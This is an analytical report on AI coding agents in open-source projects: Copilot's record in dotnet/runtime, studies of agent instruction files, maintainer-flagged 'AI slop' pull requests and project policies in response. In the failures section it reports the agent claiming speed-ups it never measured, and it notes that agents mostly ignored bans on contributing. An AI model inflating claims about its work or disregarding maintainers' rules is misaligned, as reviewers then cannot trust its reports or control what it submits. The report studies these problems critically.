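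The strongest evidence supports checks that run outside the agent. In Cuadron and Gupta's study, telling the agent once that verification had failed and allowing one attempt at repair raised the average share of completed chains from 51 to 59 percent. The repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points. For the two models that received repeated messages, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of reporting only that verification had failed. A reviewer should therefore describe the specific failure, such as "it still accepts a file containing only spaces", instead of writing "still broken".

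Reviewing models need someone to supply a good check first. When Guo's team gave them the results of the official tests, five of the six models caught more defects and rejected fewer correct patches. But those tests define which patches are correct, and a real project doesn't have them for a new change. With automatically generated tests and static checks instead, the system caught 76 percent of the defects in GPT-5.4's patches but rejected 66 percent of the correct ones.

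Any project can still easily borrow the team's rule of keeping a generated test only if it failed on the old code because the requested behaviour was missing. For the empty configuration file, the project's CI could run the new test on both versions of the code and show the reviewer that only the new version passes.

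## Ten months with an agent in dotnet/runtime

The regular-expression crash that Copilot failed to fix in May 2025 was one of its first tasks in dotnet/runtime, the repository at the core of Microsoft's .NET software platform. The team kept using the agent. Stephen Toub, who had reviewed the failed fix, describes the first ten months in Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026). People with maintainer rights requested all of the agent's pull requests, so the record doesn't include unwanted contributions from strangers.

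The post's counts are easier to trust than its explanations because anyone can check them against the public repository. The explanations may be biased, since Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells Copilot, and Toub was one of the agent's two heaviest users in the repository.

### What the success rate counts

Between 19 May 2025 and 22 March 2026, Copilot opened 878 pull requests. The team merged 535 and closed 253, and 90 were still open. The post's success rate of 67.9 percent excludes the open ones (535 / 788), and including them lowers it to 60.9 percent. Without counting open ones, the team merged 87.1 percent of pull requests from Microsoft employees and 79.7 percent of those from other people. Toub warns against reading much into the gap between Copilot and people, since people kept the harder work for themselves.

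The 788 also include 56 pull requests in which the agent changed no lines. In some, the developer had dropped the task, and in others somebody had already fixed the problem, so changing nothing was correct. Without these 56 pull requests, the rate is 73.1 percent.

The agent's merged pull requests seem to have held up. The team later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 (0.6 percent), compared with 33 of 4,251 others (0.8 percent). Reverts are a crude measure of quality, though, because they miss bugs that people fixed without a revert.

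Toub had a model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the 253 closed pull requests by reason.

| Reason for closing | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Draft expired after 30 days of inactivity | 112 |
| Wrong approach | 41 |
| Another pull request replaced it | 32 |
| The team rejected the design | 20 |
| Useful exploration | 20 |
| Too complex for the agent | 10 |
| CI or infrastructure problem | 7 |
| Already fixed | 6 |
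| Duplicate | 5 |

Toub treats the expired drafts as the team's failure, because the agent delivered something and nobody reviewed it. That may be too generous to the agent, since a developer who glances at a weak draft and decides not to pursue it leaves the same record as one who never opened it. Toub blames the agent's work for 83 closures (wrong approach, replaced or too complex), which is 11 percent of the 788. If all 112 expired drafts were also poor, the share would be 25 percent.

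### Before and after the agent could build the code

When the trial began, Copilot couldn't build dotnet/runtime. A firewall around its sandbox blocked the packages the build needed, and the repository had no file that listed the commands for the agent to run, so Copilot submitted code it had never compiled. One pull request, about reading the Unicode version on iOS, drew more than a hundred comments, many hostile, before the team locked the conversation.

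The team opened the firewall to the package feeds, wrote a copilot-instructions.md file and added set-up steps so that the build, which can take more than 20 minutes, wouldn't time out. The success rate was 38.1 percent for pull requests from before the first of these changes and 69 percent for later ones. Toub attributes the improvement to better preparation, not better models.

But the "after" figure covers almost the whole ten months. Grouping Microsoft's monthly figures shows that the rate rose in two steps.

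| Period | Merged or closed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 24 | 42% |
| June to October 2025 | 172 | 62% |
| November 2025 to March 2026 | 592 | 71% |

The first step came within weeks of the set-up changes, which left little time for models to improve. The mechanism is also clear, because an agent has to compile its code to catch its own compiler errors. The numbers alone are weaker evidence. The 38.1 percent appears to be 8 of 21 pull requests, and chance would produce a gap that large from the June-to-October group about one time in twenty. Those 21 were also the team's first attempts with the tool, when developers were still learning what to ask of it.

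The second step is much harder to explain because too much changed at once. The team kept adding instructions, such as guidelines for source generators in October and for code documentation in November. It also learned which tasks to assign, and more people took part in reviews. The models changed too. Toub was using Claude Sonnet 4 or 4.5 in October, and users could later choose a model. Toub says in the post that model upgrades noticeably improved the agent's code. The post's main lesson, that preparation matters more than the model, is therefore reasonable for May 2025 but unproven for the following winter. The team could test it by giving a current model a sample of old issues, with and without the instruction file.

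Other projects show a similar rise. *Merged, Not Measured* found that projects new to an agent accepted 37 percent of its performance fixes, while projects that had merged 20 or more of its pull requests accepted 70 percent. The rise may come from projects learning to use an agent well, but projects that already like its work also reach 20 merges sooner.

### Controlled tests of instruction files

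Experiments that change only the instruction file have found much smaller effects. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) used 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written such a file. It tested four models in their usual harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, with the developers' file, with a model-written file, and with no file.

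The developers' files raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the gain came from the weakest model, Qwen3-30B-Coder, which improved by 7.9 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.9. Model-written files lowered the share by 2 points, and both kinds of file raised the average cost of a run by up to about a fifth. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found, by contrast, that agents finished about 20 percent sooner and wrote about 20 percent fewer output tokens when they had a file. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so it is unclear whether a typical file saves money.

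The files did change how agents worked. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Toub's experience was similar. Copilot had often used a setting called InternalsVisibleTo to expose private parts of the code for testing, and did so much less after the team wrote an instruction against it. Agents seem to follow this kind of practical advice more readily than a ban on contributing, which they mostly ignored even when AGENTS.md quoted it.

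In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Claude Code passed 53.3 percent of its runs without a file and 55.6 percent with one, while Codex passed 58.8 percent without and 56.9 percent with. Most near misses came from a lack of skill that no file could supply. In one, the task required refreshing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. The study had only 17 tasks, so it would probably have missed a moderate benefit.

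These experiments only partly conflict with Toub's explanation, because none of Gloaguen's agents started in Copilot's position. The team had prepared a working environment for each task, so the agents could run the tests with or without an instruction file. In dotnet/runtime, the firewall change and the first instructions both arrived in May 2025, and the experiments make it more likely that the firewall change caused most of the improvement.

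The studies also measure different things. Toub's team tells the agent not to test the exact wording of error messages, because the wording changes with the user's language. If the agent ignored this instruction, its patch could pass a benchmark's hidden tests and still need another round of review. Instructions may therefore help an agent satisfy a maintainer without helping it solve more problems.

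Finally, dotnet/runtime has 14 million lines and can't be built with the usual commands, so its agent had more to learn from an instruction file than one working on a small Python library. The closest case in Khatri's study is opshin, a compiler whose instruction file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that warning in its prompt, Claude Code used the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run, compared with 3.7 without it. This saved time but didn't make its code any more correct.

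### Task choice

The success rate varied more between types of task than it did over the last nine months.

| Type of task | Pull requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |
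| Other | 26 | 11.5% |

Toub's explanation is that the agent does well when someone can say exactly what the change should be. Deleting obsolete code fits that description, but making code faster often doesn't, because the agent first has to find out whether an idea helps.

But changes in the mix of task types can't explain much of the later rise from 62 to 71 percent. To gain nine points that way, the team would have had to move about 30 percent of its work from performance to cleanup, and performance made up only 5 percent of the pull requests. Choosing clearer issues within each type could have contributed more. In October 2025, Toub assigned more than 20 issues from a phone during a child's birthday party, and opened 48 of that month's 86 agent pull requests. October's rate was 58.8 percent, the lowest after May, perhaps because the agent was tried on a wide range of old problems.

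Toub also contrasts dotnet/runtime with a C# toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, begun in 2025, where the agent's success rate was 77.3 percent. A new codebase has fewer hidden conventions to violate, but age alone is a poor predictor of the agent's success across these Microsoft projects. The rate was 74.7 percent for Roslyn, the decades-old C# compiler project, and 64.8 percent for Aspire, which dates from 2023.

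### Experienced and occasional users

Seventy engineers used the agent in dotnet/runtime. The ten heaviest users had a success rate of 69.2 percent, compared with 66.1 percent for the other 60, so practice with the tool made little visible difference. Individual rates ranged from the low 30s to the low 80s, which Toub attributes mainly to the tasks people chose.

A developer's experience with a project doesn't seem to change the acceptance rate either. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 9,427 closed or merged agent pull requests from 1,391 repositories up to August 2025. It counted how many of their project's pull requests each developer had written or reviewed, then classed roughly the most active fifth as core and the rest as peripheral. Projects accepted 72.8 percent of the agent pull requests from core developers and 72.3 percent of those from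 peripheral developers.

The two groups handled the work differently, though.

| | Core | Peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted work merged into the main branch | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Accepted work that a developer modified first | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Merged without any CI check | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Core developers also assigned agents more documentation and testing work, which made up 42.7 percent of their accepted pull requests. Equal acceptance rates may hide a difference in quality, since peripheral developers more often merged work without any checks. The Microsoft figures can't show whether this happened in dotnet/runtime, because Toub's groups differ in how much they used the agent and everyone in them had maintainer rights. Even the occasional users were probably closer to core developers.

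People at dotnet/runtime also pushed their own commits to 52 percent of the agent's merged pull requests, while only 10 percent of merged human pull requests received commits from someone other than the author. The agent's success rate was 86.2 percent when a person committed code to its pull request and 55.1 percent when no one did. Yu and colleagues found a similar advantage of 25 to 49 percentage points, even among pull requests with the same number of commits.

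The 31-point gap does not measure the effect of human commits, because developers seldom repair a change they have decided not to merge. Most of the 112 expired drafts are probably in the group without human commits. If all 112 are, removing them raises that group's rate to about 73 percent and cuts the gap by more than half.

The project may matter more than who starts the agent. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that about two fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests took to resolve was between repositories, after adjusting for the agent and the type of change. Agents' pull requests varied more than people's, and a rough measure of the operator's role in the project explained little of that extra variation. The dotnet/runtime record is therefore a better guide to how an agent can fail in a well-staffed project than to how often agents will succeed in another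 project.

### The failures that remained

Of the human comments on merged pull requests, 45.3 percent asked for specific code changes and only 1.8 percent questioned the overall approach. Toub infers that the agent generally understood what people wanted. But this count excludes all pull requests closed without merging, including the 41 with the wrong approach.

The agent's architectural judgement stayed weak. In one task from the birthday party, it had to make an internal hashing function use Windows' own cryptography library. It first scattered conditions for different operating systems through the code, and needed several rounds of feedback to split the code into a file for each platform. It couldn't test on Windows, and the change made some compiled programs larger. The team closed the pull request after more than 20 commits. A reviewer could tell the agent how to arrange the files,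 but the agent also needed to foresee how the change would affect other platforms and builds.

The agent also took feedback too narrowly. If a reviewer objected to InternalsVisibleTo in one file, it might remove the setting there but leave it in the other files it had changed. When Toub asked for tests covering as much of a library as possible, it stopped at 71.8 percent. When told to keep going until it reached 90 percent, it stopped at 74.9, and two more requests raised coverage only to 75.1, though the remaining code may have been hard to test.

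Toub warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat existing bugs as correct behaviour. For example, if a program wrongly accepts a configuration file containing only spaces, the agent might add a test that expects this. When somebody later fixes the bug, the test fails and the fix looks like a mistake. Tests made up 65.7 percent of the lines in the agent's merged work, compared with 49.9 percent in a sample of human work, so reviewers have a lot of them to read.

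Reading the agent's changes to existing tests also saved the team from a mistake of its own. The agent worked on an issue to make certain odd regular expressions, such as `^*`, invalid. It made the requested change cleanly and edited the tests to match. Toub realised from those edits that the old behaviour was deliberate, and closed both the pull request and the issue.

Finally, the agent claimed speed-ups it hadn't measured, such as "this improves performance by 2x". The team now requires benchmark results before merging any performance change, whoever wrote it, and has given the agent instructions for calling EgorBot, a benchmarking service. When the results on one pull request were disappointing, a maintainer asked the agent to analyse them. The agent found that its approach was flawed and tried a better one. The team still closed the pull request, but had measurements on which to base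 that decision.

### Review as the bottleneck

On a flight in January 2026, Toub opened nine pull requests through the agent from a phone. Toub estimated that each needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so a few hours of one person's spare time created 5 to 9 hours of work for colleagues. A week later three were still open, although Toub had been reminding people about them. The team eventually merged seven and closed two.

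Merged agent pull requests had a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for human ones. That count includes the agent's own replies, so the difference in human effort is smaller. A more serious problem is that two people, one of them Toub, wrote 36 percent of the human comments on the agent's work. The load was starting to spread, with 80 people commenting in February 2026, up from 12 in May 2025.

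This problem takes a different form in most projects with agents. In the pull requests that Raida and Hou studied, one developer usually did all the reviewing, so people who started too many tasks mostly created work for themselves. On a large team, the extra reviewing falls on colleagues, so developers have less reason to limit how many tasks they start. Toub wants AI tools to speed up review by pointing people to the parts that need judgement, and the repository already runs an automated reviewer on every pull request. A simpler measure would be to limit how many agent pull requests each developer can have waiting for colleagues, so that the person who starts the work shares the delay.

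## Unsolicited agent contributions and how projects respond

The maintainers of dotnet/runtime could control how much review work their agent created, but most public projects don't have that control because anyone with a GitHub account can usually point an agent at an open issue and submit the result. The maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to judge whether it is any good.

### Who pays for the review

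Code takes much less effort to write with agents, but a person still needs about as long as before to review it. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests on GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites figures from Faros AI in which the median pull request spent more than five times as long in review when a company's AI use was highest as when it was lowest.

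Suppose an agent takes 5 minutes to write a small fix and a maintainer takes 30 minutes to review it. A maintainer who runs the agent spends 35 minutes on each good fix, provided the agent gets it right. Strangers' fixes also take the maintainer 35 minutes per good fix if half of them are good and each bad one takes 5 minutes to reject. If fewer than half are good, the maintainer would spend less time running the agent and reviewing its fixes. If every bad fix needs a full review, at least 86 percent (30/35) of strangers' fixes would have to be good for them to take no more of the maintainer's time than running the agent.

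These figures are invented, but they show why some maintainers no longer want outside code. Ruiz (2026) asks in *Stay away from my trash!* why a project would want someone else to write the code if writing it is the easy part. Ruiz founded the drawing software tldraw, which now refuses outside contributions. Contributors can still help by finding problems the maintainers didn't know about, though they can report those just as well in an issue.

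Rahman and colleagues use the term *reviewability debt* for the explanation, testing and ownership that a contributor leaves out and a reviewer has to supply. In their survey of reviewers, 77.8 percent reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Only 25.9 percent called low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers a major problem, so the burden seems uneven.

When code passed the automatic checks, these reviewers were less willing to accept it without further explanation if AI had written it. About 52 percent said they would probably accept a person's refactoring, compared with 20 percent for AI-written refactoring. For documentation, the figures were 85 and 67 percent. The questions about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so these gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The most common reason for putting off a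 review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 64.9 percent selected.

### Contributors who relay comments

A *relaying contributor* pastes reviewers' comments into an agent and posts its replies, adding little or no judgement of their own. Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the data-querying software Apache DataFusion, describes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* getting what look like unedited AI replies within minutes of a review comment. Lamb calls such a contributor a "meat proxy". In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) uses "Promptsplainer" for someone who also trusts the model's explanation over the maintainer's experience.

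The agent is partly at fault if it misreads a comment it received in full. But if the contributor pasted a single comment into a new chat, the agent had no record of what the reviewer had already ruled out. In both cases the contributor should have checked the reply before posting it. Relaying comments to an agent wastes the maintainer's time even when its replies are correct, because the maintainer could have prompted an agent directly.

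Passing reviewers' comments to an agent isn't wrong in itself. A contributor who checks and corrects the agent's work is using it as an ordinary tool. A reasonable test is whether the contributor can explain the change without the agent's help. The *AI Usage Policy* of Ghostty, a terminal program, requires this of everyone who submits code.

Reviewers may find it hard to apply that test through written comments. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, a professional response to initial feedback was the strongest sign that a newcomer's AI-written pull request deserved attention, with 82.4 percent of respondents rating it highly or extremely influential. Rahman and colleagues argue that a good response is hard to write without understanding the change. Lamb's experience suggests this is becoming less true, since an agent can write a polite, specific reply in minutes.

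### Pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop

Some projects label such contributions "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output that people produce quickly and in bulk. For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or a label. After removing 173 false matches, they were left with 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 authors. These pull requests came from only 76 repositories, and two of those, huggingface/transformers and pallets/click, accounted for 42 percent.

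The earliest flagged pull request dates from July 2024, and they stayed rare until mid-2025. The monthly count then rose to 50 in October 2025 and peaked at 342 in May 2026. It was 327 in June and 335 in July, when collection ended, so it may have levelled off.

Some of the rise may reflect wider use of the word "slop". The counts also miss projects that close bad AI work without using any of the search terms. Maintainers can also mislabel a beginner's own work as AI-generated. Only 4.1 percent of authors protested, but a newcomer who is falsely accused may leave without protesting.

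Most flagged pull requests were small, with medians of one commit, two files and 37 changed lines, so triage by size would miss most of them. Two thirds linked to an issue, which makes a linked issue weaker evidence that somebody wanted the change, because anyone can tell an agent to pick an issue from the list.

Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in only 13.9 percent of the flagged pull requests, and in another 1.6 percent after a maintainer asked. These figures may understate disclosure among all AI-assisted contributors, because maintainers of projects that permit AI have less reason to flag someone who discloses it and does good work.

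Projects closed 97.9 percent of the labeled pull requests without merging them, half within about six and a half hours, and merged only 11. The low merge rate is expected, since the label usually means that a maintainer judged the work to be bad. The reasons maintainers gave are more informative, and the table lists the most common ones, along with two technical faults for comparison. A pull request could have more than one reason.

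| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Had no value for the project | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Author's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated an open pull request | 76 |
| Didn't fix the underlying problem | 64 |
| Failed to build | 42 |

According to the paper's abstract, most of the rejected pull requests had no stated reason, but the 439 without one are only about a quarter of the 1,779 that the team could still read. The transformers and click repositories account for 339 of the 439. In the other 74 repositories, maintainers gave no reason for roughly one in ten rejections. Raskin and colleagues suggest that fatigue may explain the silence, though a project may also have a policy of not answering.

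Wrong fixes and failed builds account for at most 6 percent. Better coding models would therefore solve only a small part of the problem, unless they also learned which changes maintainers want and when to leave an issue alone.

### What maintainers report

Three maintainers who wrote about their experience in autumn 2026 agree on many points, though two sound fed up and one sounds grateful.

The number and size of pull requests overwhelmed Lamb, who reviews contributions to DataFusion, over the preceding year. Some people submitted more than ten in a day. Lamb used to give newcomers priority because the project needed more programmers and teaching them would help it later. Now longtime contributors can wait weeks for a review while Lamb handles newcomers. Lamb plans to favour pull requests from people who use the software, past contributors, and GitHub accounts over a year old, as well as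 changes that others have approved. Lamb admits that this makes it hard for newcomers to build a record, but expects motivated ones to manage.

In *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much*, Saucer (2026), another DataFusion contributor, describes receiving three AI-written pull requests for one problem in a single day. Many such submissions come from students or from accounts with almost no history, and are probably well-intentioned. Saucer complains, "I could have dropped that issue into an agent just as easily."

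Saucer asks contributors to find out why the bug occurs, rewrite the description in their own words and leave the agent's failed attempts in the commit history. That history would help a reviewer, but a pull request with only one commit is weak evidence that nobody checked the work, because the median pull request in a 2014 study by Gousios and colleagues also had one commit. Raskin and colleagues use that study as a baseline from before AI coding tools.

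De Icaza, who has maintained the terminal library SwiftTerm for seven years, gives the more positive account. He estimates that about 80 percent of its pull requests now involve AI. Early AI patches covered up symptoms without fixing the cause, but over the past year they have mostly been "in the right ballpark". Users who would once have reported a bug now often send a detailed patch. De Icaza reviews a patch with Claude and ChatGPT before reading it closely, and sometimes finishes the work if the contributor disappears.

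The projects attract different contributors. De Icaza describes SwiftTerm's as users who ran into a bug in their own work. They have a reason to care whether the fix works, and Lamb wants to put such people first at DataFusion. Saucer, by contrast, describes many submissions from people looking for an open issue to solve. De Icaza's approach also takes time and money, and de Icaza acknowledges that it is harder where a few maintainers are already overworked.

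AutoGPT, a larger project that builds AI agents, also welcomes agent contributions. Its maintainer Nicholas Tindle describes them as "somebody else paying for your compute" in GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*. The project uses its pull-request template to request a test plan, worded to prompt agents to start the program and try the change. Tindle says that nearly all the pull requests now work, but that many don't fit the project's plans. Because the project has to maintain whatever it merges, he considers it legitimate to close a pull request and build the fix in-house.

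### How projects have responded

Projects have tried at least six kinds of response. They deal with different failures, and some cost honest newcomers much more than others.

| Response | What it addresses | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Reviewers not knowing that AI wrote the code | More suspicion for being open about it |
| Bans on AI-written code | Code that nobody wants to review or answer for | Loss of a common tool, and false accusations |
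| Caps on open pull requests | One person filling the queue | Small, unless reviews are slow |
| Vouching | Unwanted changes, and authors who can't explain them | A wait before submitting anything |
| Closing outside contributions | The whole cost of reviewing strangers' code | No direct way to contribute code |
| Maintainers' own agents | Agents that lack the project's context | Fewer tasks left to learn on |

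**Disclosure and bans.** Ghostty asks contributors to name the AI tool they used and say how much it helped. This tells reviewers what to look for, but it may also make them less receptive to contributors who comply. De Icaza disclosed AI use when submitting a small, tested bug fix to the game engine Godot, and the project rejected the fix under its AI rules. His team has 60 to 80 such improvements and can keep them in its own copy of Godot.

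A ban lets maintainers close AI-written work without arguing about its quality, but agents rarely obey bans, and maintainers often have to guess who has broken them. In the flagged pull requests, 117 decisions by maintainers and 54 by bots were based on little more than the work looking AI-generated. A newcomer who writes stiff English or tidy code could easily be mistaken for someone using AI.

On 17 June 2026, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count towards the limit. On 6 August, GitHub extended the limits to whole organisations (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). The mapping software project GRASS chose a generous limit of 20 to avoid bothering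 its regular collaborators (Choinière, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, 2026).

A limit on how many pull requests each person can have open suits DataFusion's problem of ten submissions from one person in a day, and GitHub quotes maintainers of AutoGPT and Homebrew who are pleased with it. It helps much less when hundreds of people each submit one. The 291 flagged pull requests in click came from 256 authors. If those authors had nothing else open there, even a limit of one would have blocked at most 35 of the pull requests (12 percent). In transformers, under the same assumption, it would have blocked at most 156 of 454 (34 percent). A limit in one repository also can't stop someone from submitting to hundreds of others, a problem GitHub says it is still exploring.

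**Vouching.** Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers haven't approved. A first-time contributor must open a discussion explaining what they want to change and why, in their own voice and without AI. According to Ghostty's contribution guide, the contributor can submit code once a maintainer replies "!vouch". In February 2026, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released the system for other projects to use. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) notes that projects can also "denounce" people to block them.

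Vouching for newcomers on request is probably the best compromise for a busy project, because a maintainer can turn down an unwanted idea after reading a few sentences. Newcomers need a good reason for the change but no track record, which is fairer than judging them by account age. An agent could still write the request, and nobody has measured how often vouching lets the wrong people through.

**Closing outside contributions.** In January 2026, Ruiz announced that tldraw would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. The project had received changes that passed its tests but made little sense. It was partly at fault, because Ruiz had been using an AI command to turn hurried notes into well-formatted issues, some of which described bugs that didn't exist. Other people's agents then wrote fixes for them. A carelessly written issue would once have put people off, but these looked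 professional, and contributors couldn't easily tell that nobody had checked them.

On 13 February, GitHub began letting any project turn off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). The browser project Ladybird stopped taking public pull requests on 5 June (Shigeoka, 2026, *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate*). Under tldraw's *Contributing*, outsiders can still report a bug and link to example code.

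Restricting pull requests moves some of the work elsewhere. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) reports that by the end of June, GitHub was also letting projects restrict who could open issues. It can also be unclear who counts as an insider. When the note-taking app Joplin limited pull requests to long-term contributors because it lacked review capacity, someone who had contributed for a year asked in the thread *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* whether they could continue.

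The web company Vercel uses its own agents to help maintain its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. By late June 2026 the project had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) describes separate agents that sort issues, reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. A person reads the evidence and merges every change.

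In one case, a user asked for a way to block certain websites from search results. One agent confirmed with a test that the feature was missing and wrote a specification. A second agent built the feature and tried it on a live search with Wikipedia blocked. A third reviewed the change, and then a maintainer merged it.

After four weeks, these agents wrote 25 to 35 percent of the pull requests the team merged each week. Open issues fell from 1,022 to 844. These results are promising, but they are not independent evidence because Vercel sells the services the system runs on. Vercel also gives no figures for bugs introduced. The main advantage is that the team can correct an agent's instructions after each mistake and learn what to trust it with. In *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026), Grammel suggests that this can take less review time than trusting the community's agents.

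Users still get their features this way, but fewer beginners will learn by building them. The web framework Astro keeps its users more involved by having its agents ask the person who reported a bug to check the proposed fix before a maintainer looks at it.

The extra caution may already be making it harder for newcomers to get pull requests merged. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories by Afroz and colleagues, in which the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18 percent lower than a statistical model predicted it would have been without the change. Either stricter maintainers or worse submissions could explain the difference. Reviewers' stated preferences are milder than some of the new rules. In the survey, only 12.6 percent favoured closing a suspected drive-by pull request because it looked like unmodified AI output, while 55.6 percent would first ask the contributor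 to show that they understood it.

### Replacing pull requests

Some developers think projects should give up pull requests altogether. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reviewed 50 company posts, project policies and essays from October 2025 to October 2026, 44 of which took a position.

| Position | Documents |
|---|---|
| Restrict who can submit pull requests | 12 |
| Replace them with something else | 11 |
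| Keep them and add tools | 9 |
| Attach new information, such as a record of the agent's session | 9 |
| Keep them but leave GitHub | 2 |
| Drop both pull requests and human review | 1 |

Only Zed, which makes a code editor, reported using a replacement for pull requests. In its tool Delta, developers write, review and merge code inside conversations with an agent. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own code this way. But Zed still accepts pull requests for its editor, because its founder didn't want to strand the people who contribute through GitHub. The documents aren't a representative sample, since 22 of the 50 came from companies selling related products. None of the measurements in the documents tested whether a new method improves review.

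The case for keeping pull requests is that they group changes for testing, give reviewers somewhere to comment, record why the project made a decision and who approved it, and let strangers propose code. Ashley Wolf, GitHub's director of open source, argues that they are "far from dead" and will become richer checkpoints for context and accountability, according to CodeRabbit's *GitHub gives maintainers a throttle for the AI pull request*. Both companies' businesses depend on pull requests, but the argument is sound. Delta serves people who already work together, which leaves out the strangers who cause most of the trouble described here.

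Two of the documents suggest that strangers could contribute by submitting a *prompt request*, a description of a change for the maintainers' own agent to carry out. Supporters might donate computing credit to pay for the work. Neither document reports a project using this approach. It would spare maintainers from reviewing a stranger's code, but they would still have to decide whether each request made sense. An agent can write a plausible request to fix a bug that doesn't exist, as happened with tldraw's own issues.
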